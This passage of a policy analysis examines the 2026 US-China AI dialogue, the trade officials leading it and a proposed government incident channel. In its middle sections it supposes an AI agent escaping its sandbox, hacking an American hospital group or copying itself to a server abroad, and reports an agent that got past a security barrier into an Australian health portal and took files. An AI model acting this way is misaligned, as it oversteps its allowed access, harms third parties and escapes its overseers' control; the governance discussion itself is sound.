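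China's foreign ministry had led the Geneva talks and announced the new dialogue in May. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, 2026).

### Did the November round take place?

It is not clear that it did. Both sides had described what they wanted from it. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a report by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to get down to specifics in November. The account listed three subjects:

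- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country doesn't report one
- how to involve more countries in AI governance

Bessent's plans overlapped with this list. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

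Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese summary (Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The summary does not mention a round of the AI dialogue. The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

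Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima promise well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese summary contains only Xi's general wish for human control, and the two governments do not seem to have published an agreed text, so one could reasonably doubt that the promise binds anybody.

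Five days after the meeting, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round of talks only as scheduled for November (Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen, so they may have held the round there without announcing it. If they did, they have not disclosed who attended or what they decided about testing or the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

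### What changes when trade officials lead?

The arrangement has advantages. As a vice-premier and former head of the NDRC, He Lifeng has the rank, which the foreign ministry lacks, to get ministries to cooperate. The trade teams also meet often and report to leaders who pay attention to trade, while the Geneva talks had no such routine to keep them going.

The main disadvantage is that trade officials on both sides are used to bargaining, so someone may suggest that the United States sell China better chips in return for promises on safety. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal. The United States would give up something it can measure for promises that are hard to check, and China would have a reason to treat safety as a favour to the United States.

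A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. Two days before the Shenzhen summit began, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. The leaders still met, but a less friendly Chinese government might have cancelled any AI talks in protest.

The change also affects which Chinese experts officials are likely to consult. Tsinghua's governance institute and its security centre have their best contacts in the foreign ministry, which used to lead the talks. CnAISDA may have gained, because its reported sponsor is the NDRC, but nobody has reported that the trade team asked it for advice. CAICT works for MIIT, and the Shanghai laboratory's director leads a standards group close to the CAC. He Lifeng could call on any of them, but he would have to go through another part of the bureaucracy.

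The United States shares responsibility for leaving out specialists. Its team included technical experts in 2024, but Treasury Secretary Bessent led it in 2026. CAISI, the American testing institute, belongs to the Commerce Department, so Bessent too has to go to another department for its expertise.

### Who would send the alert?

A lack of specialists could do the most harm in the incident channel. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its sealed-off environment and breaks into the computers of an American hospital group. The channel exists for cases like this, but before China could use it, someone would have to notice the problem, decide how serious it was and get permission to tell the Americans.

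| Task | Chinese body best placed today | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the incident | The developer, or CNCERT if the attack shows up on Chinese networks | The developer may not notice, or may keep quiet |
| Judge its severity | The CAC and CNCERT, with help from the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT | No published procedure for calling in the testers |
| Send the alert | He Lifeng's trade team or the foreign ministry | No office publicly assigned to do it |
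| Answer an American alert | The CAC, CNCERT or the security services, depending on the incident | The right body depends on facts that nobody may know yet |

The developer would probably be the first to know about an AI incident, so an alert channel between governments can't work faster than companies report to them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal after a security barrier stopped it, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI didn't apologise publicly until 28 September, according to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026).

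Under China's emergency guidelines, the company should report the attack on the hospitals. But the guidelines don't cover loss of control, so if the agent had only copied itself to a rented server abroad, the company might have concluded that it had nothing to report. American officials would want to hear about that case too.

Investigators next need to find out whether a person told the agent to attack, a hacker took it over, or it acted on its own, and whether other copies might do the same. The Shanghai laboratory is well suited to this work because it already tests whether agents can carry out attacks and replicate themselves, and CAICT knows the companies. But neither can order a company to hand over an unreleased model and its records. The CAC has much more power over companies, so it would have to bring in the testers quickly, perhaps at night or during a holiday.

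A biological incident would be harder to investigate. The laboratory did not update its biological tests in 2026, and investigators would also need help from health or military specialists, who have little contact with AI developers.

Then someone has to contact Washington. The trade team has the political mandate, but trade negotiators do not normally handle emergencies. The foreign ministry knows how to communicate with foreign governments but would depend on other agencies for the facts. The CAC would have many of the facts but has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. CnAISDA has no known staff to answer a call, although it might seem a natural choice.

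Every transfer between these bodies takes time. Sending an alert would also mean admitting that a Chinese company had lost control of its product, so officials would probably want approval from above first. The people who understand the incident are several steps away from those allowed to talk about it, an example of what the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

Suppose instead that the Americans first raised the alarm, warning that an American model was attacking Chinese power companies. The Chinese official who received the warning would have to pass it to CNCERT and the power companies within minutes, and the security services would want to know whether the attack was deliberate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre has warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an intentional attack. The official would therefore need someone on hand to judge whether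 the American explanation was technically plausible.

A military false alarm might not belong in this channel. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September that a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. If the ship had been Chinese, the two militaries would presumably have used their own crisis line. The governments have not explained which channel to use before anyone knows whether an incident is civilian or military.

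People often compare the channel with the hotline between Moscow and Washington. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the link was working by August. It connected governments that controlled their own weapons, but an AI channel also has to reach private companies and, with an open-weight model, might have to deal with users unknown to the developer.

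Accounts differ on whether the new channel is working. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that it had started. Bessent said in November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, which suggests it was not fully in place. Both could be right if officials have exchanged contact details but not written the procedures. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain what would happen after an alert.

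A joint exercise would show whether the channel works. The two governments could invent an incident, send a test alert and measure how long each takes to give a useful answer. Xiao has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. If the Chinese side had to find someone from the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT during the exercise, it would have a practical reason to include that person next time.

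### Should the governments negotiate at all?

Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, thinks Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. There is some support for this view, because China used the Geneva meeting on extreme risks to argue about chips. China still doesn't require companies to test frontier models for those risks, so its negotiators would be offering other countries a commitment that the state has not imposed at home. A promise not to build a certain kind of model would also be very hard to check.

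Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment and organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. He thinks some people in China now take extreme risks seriously enough to make a useful conversation possible, and he cites the Shanghai laboratory's tests as evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the tests' results were similar to his own company's findings.

That is good evidence that China has competent testers, but weaker evidence about the good faith of Chinese negotiators, who do not work at the laboratory and may not have read its reports.

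Singer wants the governments to start with how to test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise red-teaming, rather than with a broad deal. He thinks they should not reveal the prompts that get sensitive information out of a model, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He also wants American officials to work closely with the companies, which know their models best, while staying alert to the companies' own interests.

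McGuire's objection is much weaker against talks this narrow. If a Chinese expert explains a better way to organise a red team, an American can test whether it works, whatever the Chinese government intended. An incident alert requires more trust, since China could hide its own accidents while learning about American ones. A limit on what companies may build would require the most trust, or a means of inspection that does not yet exist.

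Several Chinese scholars also favour narrow talks. In proposals that Concordia AI collected around the May summit, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed similar subjects, including incident reports and methods for testing models. She added that China would not accept a system in which the United States set the rules and China merely complied.

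Cai also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. This could become a serious obstacle, because the criminals and terrorists Bessent worries about can download many of the best Chinese models. After Shenzhen, Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. American negotiators may see a discussion of open weights as essential, while Chinese negotiators may see it as an attack on one of their industry's main strengths.

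American commitment is also open to doubt. Trump has said that competition makes guardrails difficult, and Bessent argues that America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese sceptic could conclude that Washington wants information about Chinese AI but will accept no limits on its own. Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He thought an idea that had become American policy was an obstacle to such talks.

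The choice of delegates for the next round will be a better sign of both governments' intentions than their speeches. If China sends people who test models and can answer detailed questions about failed tests, McGuire's view will be harder to defend. If it again sends trade officials and diplomats who ask about chips, the Americans will learn little about Chinese AI safety.
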